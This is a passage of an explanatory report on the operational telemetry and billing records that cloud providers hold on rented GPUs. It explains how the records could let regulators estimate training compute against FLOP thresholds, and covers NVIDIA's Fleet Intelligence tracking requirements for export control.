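# Operational telemetry that cloud providers routinely collect on GPU instances

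## What providers record about rented GPUs, and why

Operational telemetry is the measurements and logs that a cloud provider collects about its own machines to bill customers, plan capacity and keep the machines running. For a GPU instance, which is a rented server with one or more graphics processing units (GPUs) attached, these records include how long a customer held the machine, how much power it drew, how much traffic it sent and when it broke. They exclude customer content, which is the code, data, model weights and outputs that the customer places on the machine. AI developers often train and run their models on rented hardware, so the telemetry also contains indirect evidence of what they are doing.

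Suppose a company reserves 64 servers from Google Cloud, with eight GPUs in each, and runs a job on them for one day. Nobody at Google opens a file. The following records exist all the same, most of them in the form that Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* sets out for customers:

- an account and a bill, showing who ordered which machines and a total of 1,536 instance-hours (an instance-hour is one instance allocated to a customer for one hour, whether busy or idle);
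- for each of the 512 GPUs, its power draw in watts, its temperature, the seconds it spent busy and a sign of whether its processing blocks were active;
- the bytes sent and received over the network, with separate counts for traffic among neighbouring machines and traffic to more distant ones;
- a health status for each machine, and a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that it will degrade in the next five hours;
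- for any server that stopped, a report giving the time and the cause, with a first version typically within an hour and a final one within 72 hours.

Google offers these readings only on certain machine types and only for reserved capacity. Elsewhere the list can be shorter. AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* describes GPU readings that depend on a monitoring agent and an NVIDIA driver inside the customer's instance. Crusoe, a specialist GPU cloud, also requires someone to install its agent on the machine, and then provides readings every 60 seconds, according to its *Virtual Machines Metrics*. At that rate the 512 GPUs would yield 737,280 readings a day for each quantity measured. A reading's value as evidence depends heavily on whether the provider can take it without the customer's software (out-of-band collection) or only through it (in-band collection).

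A cloud provider can see how long a customer rents a GPU, how much power it draws, and when it faults. The provider might guess from these records what kind of work the customer is running, but usually can't learn anything about the customer's data. However, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud*, the main study of what compute providers can see, that some kinds of metadata could expose details of that data.

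### The hardware

The engineering notes *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describe a modern GPU as many cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, with a block of fast memory beside them. The cores sit in parallel processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The main data-centre version of the H100, the chip that NVIDIA (2022) introduced for large-scale AI, has 132 SMs. Each SM contains four tensor cores, which perform matrix multiplication. This is the main operation in AI models, so the tensor cores do most of the models' arithmetic.

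The memory beside the chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and an H100 of this version has 80 gigabytes of it. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 141 gigabytes for the later H200 and 180 for the B200. A model whose weights and working data don't fit in one GPU's memory has to be split across several GPUs, which exchange data as they work.

GPUs communicate over links of very different speeds. A node is a single server, commonly with eight GPUs connected by NVIDIA's NVLink. For the H100, SemiAnalysis lists 450 gigabytes per second per GPU over NVLink and 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second over the network between nodes, which is one-ninth as fast. A cluster is a group of nodes linked so that they can work on one job. Creative Strategies' *GPU Networking Basics, Part 2* calls the GPU-to-GPU links collectively the back-end network, and distinguishes them from the front-end network,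 a separate Ethernet network that brings training data from storage. Google Cloud's *Networking overview* explains that Google groups the machines in large clusters into blocks and sub-blocks, and that traffic between blocks takes an extra hop.

Engineers split their jobs to suit this network layout. The technical notes *LLM training* describe a typical arrangement for a large language model. Within a node, where NVLink makes communication fast, the GPUs share the work of individual layers (tensor parallelism). Successive groups of layers are spread across nodes, 16 in this example (pipeline parallelism). Engineers then scale the job to a thousand nodes by running copies of the whole arrangement on different portions of the data (data parallelism). Each kind of parallelism produces its own traffic, some of which crosses the provider's switches.

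### Training, fine-tuning and inference

The hardware handles a model as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights by repeating three steps for each batch of examples. In the forward pass, the GPUs run the batch through the model to produce predictions. In the backward pass, they compute the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the error. In the optimizer step, they adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. When many GPUs each handle a share of the batch, they have to sum their gradients before the optimizer step. This sum is a collective operation, a data exchange in which many GPUs take part at once, and it is repeated for every batch.

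Fine-tuning runs the same loop but starts from already trained weights and usually uses a much smaller dataset. Inference is the use of a finished model. It needs only the forward pass and does not change the weights, and its load tends to rise and fall with user requests. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, with another forward pass for each. Some jobs combine training and inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training step uses the grades to update the weights.

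Google Cloud has a metric that bears directly on this distinction. It counts the seconds a job spends on productive work, and the documentation's example is the forward or backward pass of training. Customers have to set it up themselves, and those who do have more or less told the provider that the job is training. It is harder to tell what other customers are running.

### Why providers collect the records

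Billing requires the least detail, since the provider has to know which machines a customer held and for how long. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved machines for days to months. They also found that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes charge for it. No major provider publishes its exact billing procedure, but Heim and colleagues reason that accurate internal records must exist because invoices depend on them.

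To plan capacity, providers need to know how fully customers use the GPUs allocated to them. GPUs are expensive and providers want few of them idle, so their management software records what each customer requested, where each job ran and how busy the hardware was. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on how they collect and analyse such data. AWS sells a version of the same information to its customers. Its *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026) describes how customers can use readings of utilization, memory, hardware health and temperature to rent the right number of GPUs and catch faults early.

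Providers collect their most detailed data on workloads to find and repair faults. *GCE GPU monitoring guide*, by the Google engineers abhijithmp and Ketkar, distinguishes components that crash, which everyone notices, from those that merely slow down. Large training jobs are synchronous, so one slow node (a "straggler") can hold up hundreds of healthy ones. Google finds stragglers by comparing timing data from NCCL, the NVIDIA library that carries out collective operations, which typically takes up to ten minutes. It also runs continuous health checks and uses machine-learning models to forecast which GPUs will degrade. A provider that promises to keep a thousand-node job running cannot easily do without this data, although billing does not require it.

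Heim and colleagues list other motives, including marketing, detecting fraud and abuse, and meeting legal duties such as financial record keeping. For these purposes, providers mostly record information about the customer's identity and account, and little about what the GPUs did.

### Five categories of provider data

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that cloud providers can access into five categories and asked whether providers already collected the information in each. Their answers describe practices in early 2024.

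| Category | Examples | Already collected? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it, by giving false details |
| Billing-related technical information | Hardware configuration, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level technical information | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for monitoring and maintenance | To a degree, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
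| Node-level technical information | Use of the GPU's cores, use of its memory bandwidth | By some providers | To a degree, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level technical information | Code, data, hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) | No | Unclear |

The middle three rows are operational telemetry. The last row is customer content, which providers typically cannot inspect or retain because they deliberately design their services that way. They make an exception when they need access to keep the cluster healthy or to comply with a legal order.

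The evidence behind the table is fairly thin: six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, public information, and the privacy policies of AWS, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft. Privacy policies are a poor guide to which GPU counters a company reads, because they are written broadly and with personal data in mind. The node-level row needs the most care. In the appendix to their paper, Heim and colleagues say it is unusual for a provider to count an individual customer's operations by numerical precision, and that node-level readings are difficult to collect on bare-metal servers, where the customer controls all the software.

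Practice has changed since then, at least at Google. Its public documentation now lists power draw and SM activity for every GPU on its reserved AI machines. abhijithmp and Ketkar classify the GPU readings as out-of-band telemetry that Google collects at the infrastructure layer, including on bare-metal instances of the supported types. Google's list does not include memory bandwidth utilization, the other node-level example in the table. According to their documentation, AWS and Crusoe rely on agents inside the instance, which is closer to the situation in 2024.

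### Why policymakers took an interest

In October 2023 the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 set out reporting duties for developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but under this or any similar rule, a regulator who hears about a training run only from the company that ran it has no independent way to check the report.

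A provider could check a developer's claims about how it used its compute. Heim and colleagues imagine a developer who says it trained several small models rather than a single large one that would trigger a duty to report. The provider compares the claim with its own records and flags any inconsistency for investigation. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) made a related argument to the Commerce Department about export controls. They argued that an exported chip can't be recalled, whereas a provider can monitor how much compute a customer rents and cut off access at any time. They added that this wouldn't sacrifice privacy, because providers already collect usage data for billing. That argument is persuasive for a monthly total of GPU-hours, but much less so for second-by-second readings from inside a server, which providers don't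 need for billing.

A provider's records cover only its own customers, so they omit machines that developers own and cannot show the total size of a job spread across several clouds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of provider records. Many AI developers also run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues point out that when the developer and the provider are the same company, it has an incentive to shield itself, and there is no longer an independent check.

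### How much compute, what kind of work, which model

Claims about what telemetry can prove often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for trying to determine how much compute a customer used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A customer's total sets an upper limit on the size of any single job but is not enough to identify the job, because the same cluster could spend a month on one long training run, a dozen short ones, or serving a deployed model to the public.

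Workload classification means identifying what kind of work a GPU did, by distinguishing training from inference, and both from scientific computing or graphics. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) observes that many proposals for regulating compute assume, without saying so, that someone can do this reliably. Good results on cooperative customers do not show that a classifier will work on customers who disguise their work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against such customers. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* set out to stress-test one.

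Providers can learn almost nothing from telemetry about which model a customer trained or what data it was trained on. Two companies that train models of the same size and design on the same hardware, one on legal documents and the other on genetic sequences, could produce nearly identical power curves and traffic counts. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data. As a workaround, they discuss confidential computing, in which protected hardware would let a customer prove one chosen fact about a job and keep the rest hidden. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated it for this purpose in production.

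## Where the readings are taken

The provider can measure a GPU's power draw in-band, from software inside the customer's operating system, or out-of-band, from its own equipment. If one of the 512 GPUs in the earlier example draws 640 watts at noon, both methods may report that figure, but the customer can stop or falsify the in-band reading and usually cannot interfere with the out-of-band one.

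### The route through the customer's operating system

A sensor on the GPU's circuit board measures the current, and the GPU's firmware converts it into watts. The NVIDIA driver, the part of the operating system that controls the GPU, fetches the value over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server. Monitoring programs get it from the driver through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), an interface that reports utilization, memory, power, clocks and temperature. Many operators also run NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a fleet monitoring tool that adds hardware performance counters and health checks. A small program called an exporter or agent collects the values at fixed intervals, labels each with the time and the GPU's identity, and sends them to a database, which often belongs to the provider.

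Google Cloud's Ops Agent, which customers can install on a Linux virtual machine, reads NVML directly every 60 seconds. It reports how much GPU memory is in use and the share of time the GPU was busy since the last sample. For each process on the GPU, it also reports the owner, the most memory the process has held, and up to 1,024 characters of the command line that started it.

That last field reveals far more than a power reading does. Engineers often put the name of a training script, the name of a model and settings such as the batch size on the command line, where a provider could read them. The field is on the border between telemetry and customer content, and Google has it only because the customer installed the agent.

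A customer with administrator rights can remove a monitoring agent, block its connection or replace the library it calls with one that returns false readings. But a provider can't infer much from missing data, because many customers start from a stripped-down system image and never install monitoring software.

### Who controls the driver

Most rented servers have a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, between the hardware and the customer. A hypervisor can run the GPU driver itself and share one GPU among several virtual machines. For large AI jobs, providers usually assign the whole GPU to a single virtual machine, an arrangement called passthrough, because it causes almost no loss of speed.

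In passthrough, the hypervisor first detaches the GPU from the host, the physical server's own operating system. It then maps the GPU's control registers into the virtual machine's address space, so that software there can operate them directly, and sets the server's memory-protection hardware so that the GPU can reach only that virtual machine's memory. From then on, the customer's driver runs the GPU. Two drivers can't control the same device, so the host no longer has one for it, and a monitoring program that calls NVML on the host won't find the GPU.

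The host still has some information. It knows which physical GPU it assigned, when the virtual machine started and stopped, how much processor time it used, and how many bytes passed through its virtual disks and network cards. It can also see trouble on the PCIe link. Google Cloud publishes counts of PCIe errors and repeated transmissions for each GPU. (A hypervisor could technically read the virtual machine's main memory too, unless the memory is encrypted, but that would be customer content.)

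Google measures CPU use both from outside the virtual machine, through the hypervisor, and from inside it, through the Ops Agent. It warns customers that the two readings can differ. A provider with a second source for GPU power could compare it with the customer's figure, and would have reason to distrust that figure if the gap were large and persistent.

On a bare-metal instance, the customer also controls the host, so the provider has to rely on equipment that is separate from the operating system or outside the server.

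### The routes outside it

The most useful such equipment is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's circuit board. It has its own processor and network connection and keeps working when the main processors are off. It can read sensors over a slow management bus, separate from the PCIe connection that the driver uses. The 640-watt reading can therefore travel from the sensor to the BMC, across the provider's management network and into the database without involving the customer's driver.

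Network switches count the bytes and packets that pass through each port, and the provider knows which server each port connects to. In a conventional eight-GPU server, NVLink traffic never leaves the server, so an outside switch cannot count it. Newer rack-scale systems extend NVLink across servers through switches in the rack, so some of that traffic now crosses equipment that the provider manages. Google publishes byte counts for those switch ports on only one machine family, A4X, which uses NVIDIA's GB200.

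The power meter on a rack gives the least detailed reading. It measures the power drawn by everything on the rack's supply, including fans and processors, and cannot separate the power used by customers who share the rack.

| Where the provider takes the reading | Typical readings | Customer in a virtual machine with a whole GPU | Customer on bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the customer's operating system | Memory in use, performance counters, processes | Only if the agent runs | Only if the agent runs |
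| Host or hypervisor | Start and stop times, processor time, PCIe errors | Available | Largely lost, since the customer controls the operating system |
| Management controller | Power, temperature, hardware health | Available | Available |
| Network switches | Bytes and packets for each port | Available | Available |
| Rack power meter | Total power of the rack | Available | Available |

The table describes what the equipment makes possible. Whether a given provider collects the reading, and keeps it, is another matter.

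### Google Cloud's readings from outside the guest

Google has documented its out-of-band collection in unusual detail. Its August 2026 list of metrics includes each GPU's power, temperature, thermal margin (the degrees remaining before the GPU slows itself down) and SM utilization. The list describes SM utilization as a percentage, while Google Cloud's customer documentation, *Monitor VMs and clusters*, states only that a value above zero means the SMs are in use. Google also counts the bytes that each virtual machine sends within its sub-block, between sub-blocks and between blocks.

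The power, temperature and SM readings cover machine types from the A3 generation onwards, which began with NVIDIA's H100, so they exclude older A100 machines. The traffic counts start slightly later, with A3 Mega. Coverage of A3 High, the basic H100 machine, is uncertain. Google's metric list includes it for the per-GPU readings, but the guide by abhijithmp and Ketkar omits it from the families with out-of-band telemetry.

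Google also limits the GPU metrics to reserved machines. It excludes Spot machines, which it sells at a discount and can take back at any time. According to abhijithmp and Ketkar, the metrics are also unavailable on Flex capacity, which customers queue for and hold for a limited period. A developer planning a months-long training run on thousands of GPUs would normally reserve them, so the runs of most interest to regulators are likely to be covered. Someone could still train on Spot machines by saving progress often and restarting after each interruption, although this would be slow and awkward at large scale.

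Google samples these readings every 60 seconds, and a sample can take up to another 540 seconds to become visible, so a customer might wait about ten minutes to see a change. This delay hardly matters to an investigator looking back over a month, but the sampling interval does. Google classes the power reading as a gauge, meaning a value at one moment. If a training step lasts five seconds, twelve steps pass between power readings, and the rise and fall within each step is lost. The traffic counts lose less because each is the total for a full minute, so only the timing within that minute is missing. Readings like these can show that 512 GPUs were heavily used all night, but they are too coarse to show individual training steps.

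Google labels each per-GPU reading with the GPU's unique identifier, its physical machine, sub-block, block and cluster, and the customer's reservation. A provider studying the workload can use these labels to find every GPU in one reservation and check whether their power rose and fell together, as it would in a single synchronous job.

The published list doesn't reliably show how a reading was collected. Google attributes the values for the health of NVLink switches inside a server to NVIDIA's BMC, but its entries for power, temperature and SM utilization don't name the component that supplies them. abhijithmp and Ketkar include records from NCCL, the communication library, in their table of out-of-band metrics, but they also explain that a plugin in the customer's software gathers them. Google turns that collection on by default. A metric listed among Google's infrastructure readings can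 therefore depend on software that the customer can disable.

### On by default elsewhere

Collection can be on by default even when it happens inside the customer's operating system. Google preconfigures DCGM on machines that customers run through its managed Kubernetes service (Kubernetes is a system for running software across many servers) or set up with its Cluster Toolkit. The readings are in-band, but most of these customers will be collecting them without having chosen to. On other virtual machines, the customer has to install the Ops Agent.

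CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, advertises GPU and network readings with no setup and no extra charge. They include each GPU's temperature and power, and each node's traffic with the public internet. CoreWeave suggests using the traffic readings to find slow downloads, such as those of model weights from an external source. It also lets customers overlay hardware readings on records from Kubernetes and from the cluster job scheduler Slurm.

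CoreWeave does not state on its product page whether it takes the GPU readings through the BMC or through software on the node. It runs Kubernetes directly on bare-metal servers, so the readings could come from software that it manages on those servers. If so, the readings would be trustworthy only to the extent that CoreWeave controls that software. A customer who rented the same hardware with full administrator rights could interfere much more easily.

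AWS and Crusoe document GPU readings that depend on an agent inside the instance. Either company may also keep BMC readings for its own engineers. From public documentation, an outsider can assume that Google takes per-GPU readings from outside the guest on the covered machines, but can't assume that AWS or Crusoe does.

These differences complicate any rule requiring the same telemetry from all providers. One provider could comply by exporting data it already has, while another might have to change its contracts so that customers must run an agent.

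### What customers see is a minimum

Almost all of this evidence comes from customer documentation, which lists the data a provider chooses to display. The provider must hold at least that data, and there are good reasons to think Google holds more.

Google appears to have more detailed information than it shows customers. Many of its metrics give customers obfuscated names for the machine, block and cluster, but Google must know the real ones to send a technician to the right rack. Google also reduces a series of health checks to a single status of healthy, unhealthy or unknown. The models behind its failure forecasts probably also use more detailed inputs than the result the customer receives.

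Google does not explain why it excludes Spot machines. A server has the same sensors and the same BMC however the customer pays for it, so the exclusion may well reflect what Google displays rather than what it could read.

The readings Google lists for its own AI chips, called TPUs, go further than the GPU readings described here. They include memory in use, memory bandwidth, utilization of the matrix-multiplication units, and the name and version of the customer's machine-learning framework. Some may depend on Google's runtime library, which the customer's job loads, but the list still shows how much a provider can offer when it designs both the chip and its software.

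CoreWeave advertises the opposite, that customers get the same visibility it has. This can be true only of a customer's own machines. A CoreWeave team watches the whole fleet for signs of deterioration, and no single customer can compare its readings with everyone else's.

It is harder to establish how long providers keep the readings. On its product page, CoreWeave promises immediate access to stored logs but gives no retention period. Even a published period would show only how long customers can query their data. A provider might delete detailed readings sooner and keep monthly summaries, or keep fault data for years to compare hardware generations. This uncertainty could matter more than the sampling interval to an investigator who wants to reconstruct a training run six months later.

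### What NVIDIA requires from cloud partners

Contracts between companies also provide evidence, because they set out what a provider must be able to deliver. NVIDIA runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, partly in other companies' data centres. Its *Telemetry Requirements* lists the data that a cloud partner must supply to NVIDIA.

The partner must deliver metrics and logs with a delay of at most 120 seconds, preferably through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. Network telemetry must cover the front-end, back-end, and management networks, and each server's network connections. For GB200 and later systems, it must also cover the switches that carry NVLink traffic. Google's byte counts for those switches also start with GB200.

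The required logs include event records from the BMC, messages from switches, and flow logs for all traffic into and out of the virtual network. A flow log typically records which addresses communicated and how much data they exchanged, but not the contents. From a few weeks of flow logs, an investigator could learn where a customer fetched its training data or whether a cluster was answering requests from the public.

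NVIDIA leaves the exact metrics to a separate specification, and the partner must reply in writing with a timetable and the names of the metrics it can deliver, apparently because some partners don't have everything ready when they sign. The terms cover only what a partner sends to DGX Cloud, so they don't by themselves give NVIDIA readings from the partner's other customers. They set a maximum delay but no required retention period.

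### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has a second channel that can send readings further, a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. An agent on each server streams readings to a cloud system that NVIDIA runs. When NVIDIA presented the service in December 2025, it called it optional and stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the service became generally available in May 2026, free, for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

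NVIDIA (2026) describes an open-source agent that works in-band, meaning it runs in the GPU node's own operating system. The agent is built partly on DCGM, and operators install it with ordinary Linux or Kubernetes tools. The first version is for organisations that manage their own infrastructure, and two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tried it before release.

According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects the machine's host name, private and public internet addresses, operating system and driver versions, GPU serial numbers and disk usage. It also continuously collects readings, including power, memory in use, NVLink traffic, driver faults and tensor-core activity at different numerical precisions. NVIDIA gives a reason for collecting each item, and some of these reasons concern the workload. It recommends one tensor-core counter for analysing inference with models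 compressed to integers, and it suggests using the energy total to learn which workloads or tenants use the most power.

This is much more than the per-GPU readings that Google documents from outside the guest. It also has the weakness of every in-band source, since the agent needs a working NVIDIA driver and whoever controls the driver also controls the agent. A provider that manages the software on its nodes can install the agent itself, but one that hands over whole GPUs or servers needs the customer's cooperation. NVIDIA seems to have allowed for the second case. The sample values in its documentation include a disk made by QEMU, which emulates hardware for virtual machines, so the agent can evidently run inside a virtual machine.

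In November 2026 the service stopped being purely optional. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 6 November that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. The aim was to stop smuggling to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* pointed out that NVIDIA has leverage because partners get its endorsement and preferred access to its chips. At that stage enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and it was unclear whether existing partners would have to join.

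On 30 November NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-control programmes. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reported that every neocloud (a company that specialises in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement is meant to let these companies prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls. NVIDIA put current coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs, which is modest compared with the hundreds of thousands it runs in DGX Cloud alone.

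NVIDIA did not say when the new duty starts or how it will verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties or enforcement procedure. One possible method is to time messages between a GPU and NVIDIA's servers, which Exame notes can indicate the GPU's country. Tom's Hardware reported in November that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

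TecnoAndroid adds that on Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems the service can confirm cryptographically that a component is genuine and its configuration is intact. This check should make it harder to pass off one chip as another. It doesn't establish that the utilization figures from the same server are accurate, because those still pass through software that someone else may control.

An audit of where chips are needs little more than a serial number and a location. The agent's standard list also includes the readings an analyst would want to work out what the chips are doing. If many neoclouds enrol and send the full list, NVIDIA could hold comparable telemetry from competing providers, which none of those providers has. A developer who splits a job between two clouds to keep each bill small would then appear in one database if both clouds ran the agent.

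## Billing records and the upper limit on compute

A provider can calculate an upper limit on how much computing a customer did from the bill alone, because the bill gives the type of machine and the hours the customer held it.

### The fields of a usage record

AWS lets customers download the detailed records behind their invoices. AWS's *Line item details* defines the columns, and a few of them are enough to estimate compute:

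| Column | What it contains |
|---|---|
| UsageAccountId | The account that used the machine |
| UsageType | A short code for the region and the instance type |
| AvailabilityZone | The part of the region where the machine ran |
| UsageStartDate and UsageEndDate | The start and end of the period that the row covers |
| UsageAmount | The quantity used in that period, such as a number of hours |
| ResourceId | The individual server, if the customer asks for this detail |

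The customer chooses how detailed the billing records are. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* offers hourly, daily or monthly rows, with or without a separate row for each server. The one-day job on 64 servers would fill 1,536 rows at the most detailed setting. At the least detailed, it would be a single row with a quantity of 1,536, the same as for four servers running for 16 days. AWS must hold the hourly records in either case, since it can produce them on request.

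Other providers can use FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), an open standard for cloud bills that also covers accounts, regions, hourly periods and individual servers. FOCUS's *SKU Price Details* adds standard fields for the instance type and the number of GPUs. FOCUS has no standard field for the GPU model, so an analyst has to look it up from the instance type.

The analyst should also count hours rather than dollars, because discounts change the price of a machine without changing what it can compute, and the AWS export mixes usage rows with rows for fees, taxes and refunds.

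Customers can hardly falsify the hours in a billing record. The provider's own systems allocate each machine and record when the rental starts and stops, so removing a monitoring agent or tampering with a driver doesn't change the recorded hours. Editing a downloaded copy doesn't change the provider's original. Each side also checks the other, because the provider loses money if it records too few hours and the customer will complain if it records too many.

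The account field is less reliable. AWS can combine the bills of accounts that belong to one organisation, but a customer who wants to look small can open accounts under different names and leave them unlinked. Resellers cause a similar problem, because the company that owns the hardware may have a record of the reseller but not of the developer renting through it. FOCUS can identify the seller and the host separately, but this doesn't guarantee that the host learns who the final customer is.

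### From hours to operations

The bill gives the number of GPUs and the time. Two more numbers turn these into an amount of compute:

compute = number of GPUs × peak operations per second × seconds × utilization

The peak is the highest rate at which the chip can calculate at a given numerical precision. For the main data-centre version of the H100, it is about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Heim and colleagues define utilization as the share of that peak the hardware achieves. A GPU can be busy all day and still have low utilization by this definition, because its cores spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or other GPUs.

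With utilization set to 1, the 512 GPUs in the example could perform at most 4.4 × 10^22 operations in their day, since no chip can exceed its peak. A more typical utilization of 34% gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10^22, though the true figure could be higher or lower. A provider can use the upper limit to rule customers out and the estimate to decide which of the rest to examine more closely.

Regulators also set thresholds in FLOP. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose and that one trained with more than 10^25 carries systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that developers can contest the second presumption. The American executive order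 of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26.

| Threshold | H100 GPU-hours at full utilization | H100 GPU-hours at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 28,000 | 83,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | 8.3 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | 83 million |

A customer billed for fewer hours than the middle column shows cannot have reached the corresponding threshold in 16-bit arithmetic on those machines. At 34% utilization, the 512 GPUs would pass the lowest threshold in about a week but need more than 18 years to reach the highest.

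The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based approach among its methods for estimating training compute, so developers can make much the same calculation as their providers. However, the European threshold of 10^25 applies to a model's cumulative training compute, and a single month's bill may cover only part of that total.

### How many GPUs a 10^26 run needs

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 34% utilization, one H100 performs 989 trillion × 7,776,000 × 0.34 operations in that time, or about 2.6 × 10^21. The developer would therefore need about 38,000 H100s.

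Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure, around 60,000 H100s, for the same threshold, period and utilization, but they don't state the peak they assumed. A figure of 60,000 would require a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, far below the chip's 16-bit rating. They may instead have calculated for 60 days, which gives 57,000. An earlier estimate by Heim and Egan supports the lower figure. They found that a run of this size would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilization, which matches the formula's result for a peak close to 989 trillion.

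If a regulator told providers to look for customers with 60,000 H100s, a developer with 40,000 could complete the run in under 90 days without attracting attention.

Even with the arithmetic settled, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Precision | Utilization | H100s needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 22% | 59,000 |
| 16-bit | 34% | 38,000 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 26,000 |
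| 16-bit | 100% | 13,000 |
| 8-bit | 34% | 19,000 |
| 8-bit | 100% | 6,500 |

Precision has such a large effect because the H100 can calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If developers use 8-bit arithmetic for part of their training, their compute could exceed a limit calculated from the 16-bit peak. A provider who wants a true upper limit has to use the fastest rate the chip supports, which would halve the GPU-hours in the earlier table.

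The peak used here is for dense matrices, which ordinary training uses. NVIDIA often advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros arranged in a set pattern. An analyst who mistakenly takes that higher figure from a data sheet will double the estimate.

### Theoretical and empirical accounting

Theoretical compute accounting, as Heim and colleagues call it, starts from the hardware available to the customer and assumes a utilization rate. Empirical accounting replaces the assumption with measurements. The provider might read counters of the operations each GPU performed, or infer the number of operations from the data that moved through the GPU's memory and across the network. Power consumption is a rougher check, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the operations performed.

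Better measurements can narrow the range. If counters showed that a cluster had run at 22% of its peak, the provider would not have to guess between 22% and 50%. But even a measured total is still an upper limit on the compute used for any one job, because the developer might have spent part of the month on tests, or on a run that failed and had to start again.

Theoretical accounting covers every customer, including those on bare-metal servers, where the provider cannot read the GPU's counters. Cloud customers rarely share an AI chip, according to Heim and Egan, so a provider can attribute all of a GPU's hours to one account. They suggest using total chip-hours as a first filter. The provider could then save the more intrusive measurements for the few customers with high totals.

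### Why the rate matters

A developer can easily split a training run's total compute among several providers. For example, it could train on 38,000 H100s at one provider for 30 days, copy the partly trained model to a second provider for another 30 days, and finish at a third. The three stages together would reach 10^26 operations, but each provider would record only a third of that.

Heim and Egan propose warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold. In this example, none of the three providers would issue one. They also suggest that providers compare lists of customers who are close to the threshold, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names the lists have in common. The developer wouldn't be close enough to the threshold at any provider to be included in the comparison.

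Providers can identify the developer much sooner from the rate of computation. At 34% utilization, 38,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, fast enough to reach 10^26 in three months. Each provider could work this out on the first day of the rental. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend estimating both the rate and the total. The rate also helps rule out companies that reach the total slowly. A company running 1,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations after more than nine years, but nobody would train a single model that way.

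A rate threshold can also be too high. The 2023 executive order asked companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 101,000 H100s, far more than the 38,000 in the example. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models.

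### One bill, several explanations

Bills do not show idle time, although providers do record reserved capacity that goes unused. AWS (2025) labels the hours of reserved capacity as reserved, used or unused. If a customer reserves 64 servers for a day and starts only 60, the other four account for 96 unused instance-hours, which the provider can subtract from the upper limit on compute.

In FOCUS's *Capacity Reservation Status*, however, "used" means only that the customer took up that part of a reservation, whether or not the GPUs did any work. Similarly, FOCUS's *Consumed Quantity* records the volume of whatever the provider meters, so an idle hour counts as much as a busy one on a server metered by the hour.

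The bill also doesn't show how the customer divided the machines among jobs, or what the jobs were for. Take a bill for 1,250 servers with eight H100s each, held continuously for 30 days. It comes to 900,000 instance-hours, with a 16-bit ceiling of 2.6 × 10^25 operations. At least four accounts of that month would fit:

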